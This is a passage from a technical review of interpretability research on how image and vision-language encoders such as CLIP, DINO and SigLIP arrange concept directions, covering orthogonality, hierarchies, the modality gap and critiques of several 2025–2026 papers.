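Uselis and colleagues also measured how well a sum of one vector per attribute reproduces each image's embedding, because the averages can be nearly orthogonal even if changing an attribute doesn't always have the same effect. A score of 1 means the sum is exact. The trained encoders scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline, and each encoder beat the baseline on every collection.

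Before calculating the score, they kept only the part of the embedding that linear probes for the attributes use, and whitened it so that one strong attribute could not dominate. In one artificial example, an embedding with no information about the second of two attributes scored 0.991 before whitening and still scored 0.564 afterward, so the trained encoders' scores indicate only partial additive structure.

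To test whether this structure correlates with better generalization, they trained probes on 10% of the attribute combinations and tested them on held-out combinations. Probes were more accurate on encoders with higher additive scores. The relationship also held for DINO and for training sets with 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations.

Some of this relationship comes from how the score works. If each probe's output depended only on its own attribute, the part of the embedding used by the probes would be exactly additive. When other attributes also affect the outputs, both the score and the accuracy tend to fall. But Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that allow perfect classification with additive scores as low as 0.32. The correlation is consistent with their theory, but it supports the theory less strongly than a correlation between two independent measurements would.

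### Beards, moustaches and neckties

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has labels for 40 traits, many of which are much more common in one sex. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* studies networks trained on these portraits to recognize blond hair. It compares the correlations between the labels with the cosines between the networks' *concept activation vectors*, the usual name for concept directions in image classifiers.

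The two tables have similar blocks. Vectors for high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth point in similar directions, as do those for beard and moustache. The vectors for moustache and makeup, which seldom occur together, point in opposing directions. The paper shows this similarity visually but does not calculate how closely the cosines match the correlations.

We would expect this pattern even if the networks represented the traits separately. The paper estimates each vector by regressing the activations on the trait's label, which for a yes-or-no label gives a vector in the same direction as the mean difference. As in the earlier example of language and sex, a label correlation of 0.5 can put two mean differences 37 degrees apart even when the encoder's directions are orthogonal. The overlap between the beard and necktie vectors may therefore come from the men in the sample who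 have both.

The overlap in this example shows that vectors estimated one at a time mix the two traits, but a method that considers both together might still separate them. The overlap therefore doesn't establish the stronger conclusion that *ICON decomposition* (2026) draws from it, that the traits "cannot be told apart from the representation alone".

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* offers some evidence that attribute vectors can be made orthogonal and still separate images with and without each attribute. Its method adjusts all the vectors together and penalizes any nonzero cosine between them. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly orthogonal and, on average, separated the images nearly as well as before. The effect varied by attribute, and in one network separation improved the most for pale skin and worsened the most for young people.

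The penalty makes the final vectors orthogonal, which is easy in a space with far more dimensions than traits, so their right angles reveal little about the network. The effects of the adjusted vectors on images are more informative. In a model that generates faces, adding the original necktie vector also gave people moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted vector added a necktie with less effect on the rest of the face. If the model had represented neckties and moustaches along a single direction, no adjustment could have separated them. The separation suggests that much of the overlap came from the sample, although the evidence is only a few example pictures.

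A second experiment used artificial additions to control the correlation. The researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use it as a clue. They also put a white box on half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. They then tried to stop the network from using the timestamp by removing its direction from the activations:

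- With the original vector, accuracy improved slightly on pictures that all had a timestamp, but dropped sharply on pictures without any additions.
- With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both.

Making the vectors orthogonal makes sense here because the timestamp and the box are unrelated objects. It is less clearly justified for a beard and a moustache, which are both facial hair. Some of the overlap between their vectors may reflect what the traits have in common, and orthogonalization would remove that too. Re-estimating the original vectors from faces where the two traits are uncorrelated would show how much overlap remains.

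Other methods require concept directions to be orthogonal from the start. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) searches without labels for orthogonal detector directions, chosen so that only a few detectors respond to any one image patch. These directions can help explain a network, but we can't infer from their angles whether the network itself arranges concepts orthogonally.

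### A dictionary of 32,000 directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, also searched for directions without using labels, but didn't require them to be orthogonal. They studied DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each vector from about eight directions in a dictionary of 32,000. The reconstructions captured more than 88% of the variation in the vectors.

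Since 32,000 directions can't all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions, Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with a *Grassmannian frame*, the arrangement that makes the largest absolute cosine between any two directions as small as possible. Their best approximation of this frame had a largest cosine of 0.066, which puts every pair within four degrees of a right angle. With 32,000 random directions, the largest cosine among the 512 million pairs would be roughly 0.2.

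Most pairs of directions in DINOv2's dictionary are also close to orthogonal, but the dictionary has more large positive and negative cosines than either comparison. Its directions also concentrate along certain axes. Directions that matter for the same task, such as finding object boundaries, are more similar to each other than randomly chosen ones.

Some pairs of directions are almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts, vertical and horizontal lines, and a person on the left and a person on the right. These pairs are not nearly orthogonal, but they are compatible with linear concept directions. The autoencoder can only add positive amounts of a direction, so it needs two dictionary entries to represent the two ends of one axis.

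The method may also account for some of the similarity between directions. Fel and colleagues required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real DINOv2 activations, to make results more stable across training runs. These averages retain whatever the activations have in common, including their mean and the axes along which they vary most. The random directions and the Grassmannian frame are not restricted in this way. Comparing the dictionary with random weighted averages of activations would show how much of the departure comes from the learned concepts.

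How often two entries are active together explains little about how similar their directions are. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for only 8% of the variation, and Fel and colleagues add that a linear reconstruction method guarantees some positive correlation. This weak correlation seems to contrast with language models, where features that are active together tend to lie close together. However, the autoencoder's limit of about eight entries per patch may hide part of the relationship. If two entries are nearly parallel, one can replace the other, so activating both adds little to the reconstruction.

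### Mixtures of prototypes

These departures led Fel and colleagues to propose an alternative, the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*. In this hypothesis, prototypes come in groups, such as rabbit and fox among animals, or brown and white among colours. Each patch vector is the sum of a few mixtures, each combining the prototypes of one active group. The weights in a mixture are never negative and add up to 1, so every mixture lies within the shape whose corners are the group's prototypes.

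The *Minkowski sum* of two shapes is the set of all points made by adding a point in one to a point in the other. For example, adding a horizontal line segment to a vertical one gives a rectangle. If three animal prototypes form a triangle and two colours form a segment in a separate dimension, their sum is a prism. The hypothesis can therefore combine the simplex expected for categories with the additive structure expected for independent attributes, but it doesn't require the triangle to be equilateral or the segment to be perpendicular to the triangle.

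It also makes a different prediction about steering than the usual linear view. In the linear view, we can keep adding "rabbit" to a vector indefinitely, but a mixture reaches its limit when it consists entirely of the rabbit prototype. Going further takes the vector outside the range of normal activations, which might explain why strong steering often stops working or has the opposite effect.

The transformer architecture partly motivates the proposal. Each head in an attention layer computes a weighted average of a set of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then transforms the heads' outputs linearly and adds them together. Fel and colleagues prove that the result lies in a Minkowski sum of shapes, one per head, whose corners are set by the vectors that head averages. But those vectors come from the image being processed, so the corners differ between images. The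 proof therefore doesn't establish the more interesting part of the hypothesis, that all images share a fixed set of prototypes such as "rabbit" and "brown".

Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. They found that about ten prototypes per image could reconstruct the image's patches as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. This comparison favours the prototypes because they are fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. They also found groups of prototypes that tend to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts.

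Their remaining observation is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The straight line between two patch vectors quickly moves away from real data, while a path through neighbouring patches stays close. A Minkowski sum of such shapes is convex, so it contains the whole line between any two of its points. If the patch vectors filled the sum, straight lines would also stay close to the data. The observation could still fit the hypothesis if real patches occupy only part of the sum, for example because few groups are active at once, but it would also fit many other curved arrangements.

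If the hypothesis is right, some angles between concepts have no definite value. Adding a vector to every animal prototype and subtracting it from every colour prototype would leave every sum of an animal and a colour unchanged. This would change the angle between the "rabbit" and "brown" vectors, but not the angle between the rabbit-to-fox and brown-to-white differences. Uselis and colleagues prove that additive representations have the same ambiguity, which is why they subtract each attribute's average before measuring angles.

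## Parent, child and sibling concepts in image and language models

Park and colleagues reported hierarchical orthogonality, the right angle between a parent concept and the step to its child, in the unembedding vectors of language models. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to find the same pattern in image encoders, in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They mainly ask whether different models learn the same geometry, and use the angles between parents and children to explain why models might.

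### One taxonomy in 44 models

Shang and colleagues studied 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. The vision models came in three sizes and included supervised classifiers, CLIP, SigLIP, and encoders that learn without labels (DINO, MAE and I-JEPA). The language models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families.

The concepts are classes from ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled photographs, that also appear in a list of common English words. Their parents, children and siblings come from WordNet. Each concept's vector is the average, or centroid, of the concept's members. Before measuring angles, the researchers reduced each model's representations to the 500 dimensions with the most variance, subtracted the average and whitened the result.

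They report three regularities:

- A child's vector and its parent's have a cosine of about 0.72, averaged over layers and pairs.
- The step from parent to child has a cosine of about 0 with the parent.
- The steps from a parent to two of its children have a cosine of about −0.30.

The first two values together determine the vectors' relative lengths. If the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent, the three vectors form a right triangle with the child as its longest side, so the parent must be 0.72 times as long as the child. If the parent and child were equally long with the same cosine, the step would be at 112 degrees to the parent. The right angle depends on the parent being shorter, and averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter.

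### What a random reference rules out

As a control, Shang and colleagues replaced the parent with a randomly chosen reference. The table compares their measurements with the values we would get by averaging four sibling vectors of equal length.

| Cosine between | Real parent | Random reference | Average of four similar siblings | Average of four unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
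| Step to child, and parent | about 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The −0.71 is the cosine of 135 degrees, the usual angle when the parent and child vectors are unrelated and equally long, so it doesn't depend on what the models have learned about hierarchies. The control therefore shows that a parent is not an arbitrary concept, which the cosine of 0.72 had already shown, but not whether an average of the children would give the same right angle. The randomly chosen parents in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* have the same limitation.

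The 0.73 is more useful. The steps from an unrelated reference r to two siblings both contain −r, so their cosine is (1 + s)/2, where s is the cosine between the siblings. A cosine of 0.73 gives s = 0.46, compared with about 0 for unrelated concepts. Siblings such as dog and cat are therefore similar in these models, and averaging can't explain this similarity because the calculation doesn't use the parent.

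### What averaging reproduces

If a parent is the average of its children, the steps to the children are orthogonal to the parent on average. If the k children are also equally long and equally similar to each other, the cosine between any two of those steps is −1/(k − 1), so a value of −0.30 corresponds to about four siblings. The cosine between child and parent is then

$$\sqrt{s+\frac{1-s}{k}},$$

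which is 0.77 for s = 0.46 and k = 4. Averaging thus reproduces all three regularities to within 0.05, even if training does nothing in particular to put parents at right angles to their children.

The number four is only a rough guide because families differ in size. Suppose three families have two, four and ten children. The average cosine between sibling steps is −0.48 if every family counts equally, but −0.15 if every pair of siblings counts equally, because the largest family has most of the pairs.

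Shang and colleagues describe a concept's vector only as "the centroid over its members". They don't specify whether the members of "dog" are photographs labelled "dog", photographs of its breeds, or the breeds' own vectors. If they averaged the breeds' vectors, the identity holds exactly. If they pooled the breeds' photographs, it holds with breeds weighted by their number of photographs. Even if "dog" had its own photographs, each would show a particular kind of dog, so their average would probably lie near an average of the breeds' vectors.

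The cosine of −0.30 also suggests that the parent lies among its children. If each child differed from the parent in an unrelated way, the steps from the parent to two siblings would have a cosine of about 0. Errors in a separately estimated parent would make the cosine positive, because both steps start from the same misplaced point.

### The same angles at every layer

The three regularities hold at every layer of the models, and Shang and colleagues conclude that they are a structural feature of the representation. But they note that the early layers of vision transformers mostly hold low-level visual features, and that meaning emerges later. Averaging child vectors would produce the same right angle even in a layer that represented only colours and edges. Averaging therefore explains the pattern's presence at every layer at least as well as a learned hierarchy does. A simple check would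 be to apply the parent-child test to the untrained networks that Shang and colleagues already use as a baseline when comparing models.

They also plot the cosine between parent and step for individual WordNet pairs in MAE, SigLIP, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. In all four models, the values are spread symmetrically around zero, with a slightly narrower spread in the vision models. MAE learns without labels or captions, so this is evidence that the pattern doesn't require named outputs. However, averaging would centre the values at zero in MAE too, so the pattern isn't evidence that MAE has learned a hierarchy.

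The spread of the cosines could be more informative than their centre. If the parent vector is the average of its children's vectors, and those all have the same length, the cosine is positive for a child that resembles its siblings more than usual and negative for one that resembles them less. In an encoder that relies on appearance, for example, whale should have a negative cosine among mammals. Comparing the outliers in vision and language models would show whether the same children are typical in both.

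### A classifier built on the hierarchy

In one related method, the parents are averages by definition. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, designed an image classifier around hierarchical orthogonality. It explains a picture by a path through a tree of concepts. For a cat, it approximates CLIP's image vector x as

$$x\approx\alpha_1 v_{\text{animal}}+\alpha_2(v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}})+\alpha_3(v_{\text{cat}}-v_{\text{mammal}}).$$

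The method works down from the top of the tree. At each level, it searches only the children of the concept just chosen, and it keeps several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong. An ordinary sparse decomposition can choose any concept at any point, so it may use both "animal" and "vehicle" to explain one picture.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the steps from parent to child concepts are at right angles to the parents in CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet. The cosines were close to zero, while those for random pairings were much higher. However, they computed the vector for every concept above the lowest level as the average of its children's vectors, which guarantees near-zero cosines on average for any tree.

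Another of their measurements is better evidence about CLIP. They drew a cone around each concept's vector, wide enough to contain all the concepts below it, and counted how many unrelated concepts fell inside. Most branches were compact and well separated. This suggests that CLIP places related classes near each other, because averaging puts a parent among its children but doesn't keep unrelated concepts out of the cone.

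They also prove that the ideal arrangement needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions for a tree with L levels and b children per parent. The lowest parent and its L − 1 ancestors take up one dimension each, and its b children need b − 1 more to form a regular simplex. WordNet's tree for ImageNet has 14 levels and at most 25 children per parent, which gives 38 dimensions, and CLIP has 768. This minimum covers only one path and one set of siblings. Keeping separate branches orthogonal to each other as well would take more.

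On ImageNet and two smaller collections, the classifier recovered the correct path more accurately than the other interpretable methods. With only a few ImageNet pictures per class, it also labelled the pictures more accurately. These gains don't test for orthogonality, because the classifier has a separate advantage over methods that can choose any concept. It can only choose paths that exist in the tree, and Nguyen and colleagues score its explanations against the same tree. The classifier also beat a baseline that descends the tree by taking the nearest concept at each level, but that baseline follows a single path and can't correct an early mistake, as the classifier can. The proof of the classifier's advantage also relies on the narrower search, not on orthogonality.

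### Controls that would separate the explanations

The right angle between a parent and the step to its child can disappear when parent and child have separate examples. Gangloff used separate texts for mathematical concepts and found a cosine of −0.67 to −0.68 between a parent and the step to its child, compared with −0.70 for random parents. For equally long vectors, −0.67 to −0.68 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.1 between parent and child. Because his concepts were hardly similar to their parents, his result doesn't show what separate examples would do to concepts with a parent-child cosine of 0.72.

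For image encoders, using disjoint sets of photographs for the parent and child concepts would be a reasonable first step. But the parent's photographs would still show various child concepts, so a right angle could still appear even if the encoder had not learned orthogonality.

Testing shuffled families would be more informative, and would also have strengthened the test on Gemma. If Shang and colleagues' parent vectors are in effect averages of their children's vectors, the cosines of 0 and about −0.33 should reappear in shuffled families, and only the cosine between child and parent should fall, to about 0.50 for families of four. The right angle would then not be evidence about the taxonomy, though the higher similarity between child and parent in real families would be.

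A stricter version of the test would leave the tested child out of its parent's average. For a family of 25 equally long children with pairwise cosines of 0.46, the cosine between the parent and the step from the parent to the omitted child would be about −0.04. For 25 unrelated concepts, it would be −0.20. The test suits small families less well because an average of three siblings still contains much of each sibling's individual variation. With four children, the cosine would be −0.27 for the regular family and −0.50 for unrelated concepts, so even a perfectly regular family would appear to fail. In a large family, a child passes if it resembles its siblings about as much as they resemble each other, and averaging can't create that resemblance.

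### The same steps in different models

Shang and colleagues' comparison between models has stronger controls. For each pair of models, they found the single rotation, possibly with a reflection, that best aligned the two sets of vectors on 10,000 concepts, then tested it on 10,000 others. They measured agreement on the step from concept j to concept i, which they call a *displacement*, as cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ), where a and b are the aligned vectors in the two models. They also measured whether each concept has the same position in both models, using cos(aᵢ, bᵢ), and repeated the tests on single photographs and captions from another collection, Flickr30k.

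| Models compared | Concept positions | Concept displacements | Displacements between single photographs or captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| One of each | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Displacements in untrained networks had cosines close to zero, so the agreement comes from training. A cosine of 0.91 means that the step from cat to dog in one language model is typically about 24 degrees from the same step in another. Between a vision model and a language model, the typical angle is about 61 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in 500 dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart.

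Two models could both have these right angles without agreeing in this way. Suppose each places dog, wolf, cat and lion at the corners of a square around their parent, perpendicular to the parent's vector. The order around the square is dog, wolf, cat, lion in one model and dog, cat, wolf, lion in the other. In both models, every step from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent's vector, and the sibling steps have an average cosine of −1/3. But dog and cat are at opposite corners in the first model and adjacent corners in the second, so no rotation can make the two arrangements match. The agreement between real models therefore reflects details that the three regularities don't determine, such as which siblings are most alike.

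Shang and colleagues nevertheless use the right angles to explain the agreement on single photographs. In their account, photographs are weighted combinations of concepts, so they inherit the concepts' shared directions if parents and children are orthogonal. In simulations with 84 artificial concepts, agreement fell as the angles moved away from 90 degrees. But if one rotation matches all the concept vectors exactly, it also matches every weighted combination of them, whatever the angles between the concepts, so this inheritance doesn't require orthogonality.

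Averaging over photographs is another, simpler explanation for why agreement is higher for concepts than for single photographs, and it requires no special role for concepts. If just over half of a displacement's squared length is specific to one model and varies randomly between photographs, averaging four photographs per concept would raise the cosine from 0.45 to 0.77, compared with the 0.73 that Shang and colleagues measured.

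Similar training data may also explain part of the agreement. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the language models were trained on overlapping collections of web text. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, strong correlations in the data were enough to produce nearly the same arrangement from different starting weights. This problem affects the comparison between vision and language models less because their training data have different forms.

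Captions don't explain that comparison either. On single photographs and captions, DINO's agreement with Llama 3 (0.306) was almost the same as CLIP's (0.311). *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) provides independent evidence that image encoders can learn conceptual information without text. The study averaged the image embeddings for each of 1,854 kinds of object, trained linear probes to predict 278 attributes, such as being edible or laying eggs, and tested the probes on held-out objects. Encoders trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on attributes about an object's function or general knowledge about it. The encoders may have succeeded because objects that look alike often share a use or an origin. Image encoders therefore have much of the information a taxonomy would need, whatever the angles between concepts.

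### Positions, directions and the Platonic hypothesis

Shang and colleagues present their results as resolving a wider debate. Huh, Cheung and colleagues, in *Position*, proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that the distances between inputs in vision models and in language models become more similar as the models get larger. They mostly tested this by comparing nearest neighbours. If three of the ten inputs closest to a picture in one model are also among the ten closest in another, the agreement for that picture is 0.3. A measure based on all the pairwise similarities showed only a weak trend.

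Critics questioned this evidence in 2026. Shang and colleagues report that Koepke, Zverev and others found that agreement between models declines in larger tests, and concluded that no shared model of reality exists. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose, more moderately, that models converge only on which inputs are close to each other. After they calibrated the similarity scores, overall similarity no longer rose systematically with model size, but agreement about these local neighbourhoods still did.

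Shang and colleagues argue that both sides compared the positions of inputs, but that models share the directions between inputs. Some of this difference between positions and directions may only reflect where each model's origin lies. Suppose one model places dog at (1, 0) and cat at (0, 1), and another shifts both by (−1, −1), which puts dog at (0, −1) and cat at (−1, 0). Dog's position in the first model is then at right angles to its position in the second, and the same is true of cat, but the step from dog to cat is (−1, 1) in both models.

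One of their baselines suggests a shift of this kind. The difference between two models' vectors for one input was nearly parallel to the difference for another input, with average cosines of 0.87 to 0.96, so most of the difference was the same for every input. Subtracting each model's average should remove a constant shift, and it is unclear why it remained. Without the shift, agreement on positions and on displacements would be nearly equal for unrelated concepts with vectors of similar length. The choice of origin also matters within a model, because moving the origin changes the parent's vector but not the displacement from parent to child.

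The training experiments fit this interpretation. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, the positions hardly changed from the original model, but the agreement on displacements in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72. A large component common to all images would keep the positions similar while the differences between images changed. The experiment shows that the two measures can change separately, but not that models store meaning in directions rather than positions.

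The number of dimensions kept also affects the comparison. For single photographs, vision models' agreement on displacements was 0.69 with 20 dimensions and 0.48 with 500. Whitening gives every dimension equal weight, so keeping more of them lets minor differences between the models count as much as the main axes of variation. Language models' agreement was 0.84 with either 20 or 500 dimensions.

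*The Platonic Universe* extends the comparison between models to images and spectra of galaxies, but it compares neighbourhoods and overall similarity rather than parent and child concepts.

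## Encoders that map images and text into one space

Unlike DINO and MAE, CLIP and SigLIP produce caption vectors that can score images for named concepts. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) made a readout for each ImageNet class by averaging the vectors of about 80 descriptions. In a small CLIP model, these readouts labelled 60% of images correctly, compared with 75% for a linear classifier trained on the image vectors. Caption vectors are therefore useful but not optimal readouts, and a concept direction estimated from captions may differ from one estimated from images.

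### The modality gap

Image and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, even when the captions describe the images. Researchers call this the *modality gap*. CLIP and SigLIP vectors have length 1. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart in CLIP and 1.04 apart in SigLIP.

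Liang and colleagues, who identified the gap in 2022, attributed it partly to the random starting weights. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders start with different cones. To remove this cause, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them with CLIP's loss to match altered views of the same handwritten digit. The two sets of vectors overlapped at first, but separated almost immediately when the loss had a low temperature, which makes it sensitive to small differences in similarity. A gap can therefore form without text or different starting weights. Mager and colleagues attribute the separation to the loss, which penalizes similarity between mismatched inputs. Because these inputs always come from different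 encoders, training can push the encoders' outputs apart.

A small example shows how the gap affects angles. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and the third is 2 for every picture and −2 for every caption. Centring subtracts the average picture from the pictures and the average caption from the captions, which removes the third coordinate.

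| Pair | Raw cosine | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of a red circle and a red square | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pictures of a red circle and a blue square | 0.33 | −1 |
| Picture of a red circle and its own caption | −0.33 | 1 |
| Picture of a red circle and the caption "blue square" | −1 | −1 |

The offset raises the cosines between pictures and lowers the cosine between a picture and its caption. It does not change the steps from red to blue and from circle to square, which are orthogonal before and after centring. A constant offset therefore does not affect attribute directions estimated from differences, but it does change the angle between the raw vectors for "a cat" and "a dog". The ranking of captions also stays the same, because the offset subtracts 4 from every dot product between a picture and a caption.

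*COMET* (2026) describes earlier work that models the gap as a constant offset plus random noise. *TextME* (2026) uses centring to train a network on text vectors alone and then apply it to vectors from other kinds of input.

Real offsets are less regular. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average caption lay along the direction in which the pooled image and caption vectors vary most, which means that the gap dominates the pooled variation. However, captions for different classes lie at different positions along this direction. Subtracting the offset from the images alone changed 27% of the predicted classes and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Fully centring both images and captions raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

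The offset also depends on the data. Dhimoïla and colleagues calculated the averages on images and captions from the web and subtracted them from COCO's vectors. In CLIP, this only reduced the distance between COCO's averages from 0.81 to 0.35. Researchers should therefore calculate the averages from data similar to what they study, but not from just the few concepts they want to compare. Subtracting the average of those few would make their vectors sum to zero, which can by itself produce simplex-like angles.

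### An argument that no such space is ideal

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that a space of unit vectors compared by cosine can't meet several natural requirements at once. They state four, each as a set of inequalities between cosines:

- *Content:* A picture is closer to captions naming its objects than to other captions, and pictures of the same object stay close when its attributes or position change.
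- *Binding:* A red car with a black ball has a different vector from a black car with a red ball.
- *Space:* Pictures that share a location or spatial relationship are closer than pictures that do not.
- *Negation:* "Not a chair" is far from "chair", and two negated captions are closer to each other than the two objects they negate.

They claim that a space that meets the content requirement can't meet any of the others. Their argument starts with a picture of two objects. They choose the vector that is as similar as possible to those two objects and as dissimilar as possible to all the rest. If the objects' vectors are x₁, …, x_M, this vector points along

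$$2(x_1+x_2)-\sum_{j=1}^{M}x_j.$$

Kang and colleagues assume that the sum over all objects is about zero, which leaves x₁ + x₂. They also assume that an attribute such as red adds the same vector to any object. A red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball therefore both become car + ball + red + black.

This last step works whatever the angles between the object vectors, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The angles matter earlier, where the vectors must sum to zero. The vectors of a regular simplex centred on the origin do, but orthogonal vectors don't. With 100 orthogonal unit vectors, the sum has length 10, and the chosen vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of the two objects in the picture.

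Even if the object vectors add, the attributes need not combine so simply. Suppose car and ball each contribute 1 along their own axes, and red and black each contribute 0.3 along theirs. Suppose also that the picture of the red car and black ball has 0.3 on an extra axis, and the picture with the colours swapped has −0.3. The two pictures then have a cosine of 0.92 and are still closer to "car" and "ball" than to any other object. Captions with the same extra coordinate would match the right pictures, so the content and binding requirements are compatible. The argument rules out binding only in a purely additive space, where red adds the same vector to every object.

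The spatial argument has a similar weakness. The first of three pictures shares a location with the second and a spatial relationship with the third, so its vector should resemble both of theirs. Kang and colleagues conclude that it can't, because they derive vectors in which the second and third pictures deviate in opposite directions from what all three have in common. But their requirement also allows the second and third to deviate by (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a first picture that deviates along (1, 1) then resembles both. The contradiction they derive doesn't depend on a simplex or on orthogonal objects.

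### Why negation seems to fail

The simplex matters most for negation. Kang and colleagues require every pair of objects to have the same cosine, so that all objects are equally distinct, and conclude that the objects form a regular simplex, with cosines of −1/(M − 1) for M objects. However, orthogonal vectors also have equal cosines, so this requirement doesn't imply a simplex.

They then choose the vector for "not a chair" to be similar to every object except the chair. It points along the sum of all the objects minus twice the chair. In the simplex the sum is zero, so "not a chair" is the exact opposite of "chair". Reversing both vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are as far apart as "chair" and "penguin". The two negations should be closer, since many pictures contain neither a chair nor a penguin.

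The same method works with ten orthogonal objects. The vector for "not a chair" has a cosine of −0.32 with "chair" and 0.32 with every other object. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" have a cosine of 0.6, while "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0, so all the negation inequalities hold. Kang and colleagues conclude that negation fails for orthogonal objects too, but they reuse the result that "not a chair" is the opposite of "chair", which depends on the object vectors summing to zero.

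A simplex doesn't make negation impossible either. Its M corners occupy only M − 1 dimensions, and Kang and colleagues assume that the space has at least M, so at least one direction is spare. We can build the vector for each negated caption by adding 0.8 times the same spare direction to −0.6 times its object's vector. With ten objects, two negated captions again have a cosine of 0.6, and "not a chair" is still further from "chair" than from anything else. The contradiction comes from how Kang and colleagues choose the best vector for each negated caption, since other vectors meet the requirements.

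The simplex in this argument is assumed rather than measured, so the argument isn't evidence about how CLIP arranges its concepts. CLIP does fail in practice, though. A standard CLIP model chose the right caption 22% of the time on a test of attribute binding and 39% on a test of negation, where guessing would give 25%. Kang and colleagues trained a small network to score the cosines between every word token and every image patch. This raised accuracy on a spatial test from 30.5% to 63.7%, so the tokens and patches contain information that the usual single cosine doesn't use.

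### Shared and modality-specific concepts

Sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP often learn separate dictionary entries for images and text, even though CLIP is trained to match the two. Dhimoïla and colleagues looked for shared concepts by assuming that a concept truly shared by images and text has the same energy, meaning average squared activation, in both. They call this the *Iso-Energy Assumption*.

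They trained autoencoders on six CLIP and SigLIP models, with a million examples from the web. Each autoencoder finds the dictionary entry that best matches a vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on the remainder, up to 20 times. Their *aligned* version also receives a small reward when an image and its caption activate the same entries in similar proportions. On artificial data whose concepts were identical across modalities, this reward raised the match between learned and true activations from 0.29 to 0.52. When the concepts' directions differed between modalities, both versions scored about 0.8, so the reward did not create false shared concepts.

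They count an entry as shared if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy, so an entry with 19 times as much energy in images as in text could still count. But they report that most entries are close to 0%, 50% or 100%, so the exact limits matter little.

Most entries were shared between images and text, and these often represented colours, objects or actions. A few entries specific to images or text had very high energy. Within each modality, these high-energy entries were nearly parallel and never active together, so they appear to be slight variations of a constant offset. Some of them still responded to recognizable content, such as news-style captions. Other modality-specific entries represented features such as badly cropped pictures.

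The shared entries were nearly orthogonal to the direction separating images from captions, but this doesn't determine the angle between two shared concepts. The method also makes this result more likely, because after the autoencoder subtracts an offset entry, the remainder is exactly orthogonal to that entry. Entries learned from such remainders will tend to be orthogonal to it too.

Dhimoïla and colleagues then removed the modality-specific entries and compared the result with centring. The table shows the distance between the average image and the average caption, and how often the correct match ranked first among 256 candidates. All vectors are the autoencoder's reconstructions.

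| Change | CLIP: distance | CLIP: correct matches | SigLIP: distance | SigLIP: correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 88% | 0.97 | 91% |
| Centring images and captions | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 | 92% |
| Removing modality-specific entries | 0.04 | 76% | 0.03 | 90% |

Their conclusion that removing these entries closes the gap without harming performance does not hold for the small CLIP model. Across all six models, removal lowered the share of correct matches by an average of 2.6 percentage points, while centring raised it by 1 point.

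Removal did make images and captions more alike in other ways. In CLIP, a classifier using only the distance to nearby images could still tell captions from images 99% of the time after centring, but only 63% of the time after removal. So the gap is more than a constant offset, and a concept direction estimated from captions may not match the one estimated from images, even after centring.

The shared entries can also help edit an image vector using text. Adding the vector for the caption "is not red but blue" to the vector for a picture of a ruby should give a vector close to that of a picture of a sapphire. In a test on fashion photographs, keeping only the caption's shared entries made the edited vectors more like real image vectors and slightly improved retrieval, from 79.4% to 81.2% in SigLIP. Part of this benefit probably comes from removing the caption's offset. Subtracting the average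 caption vector first would show how much the shared concepts add.

### Coloured shapes in models that answer questions

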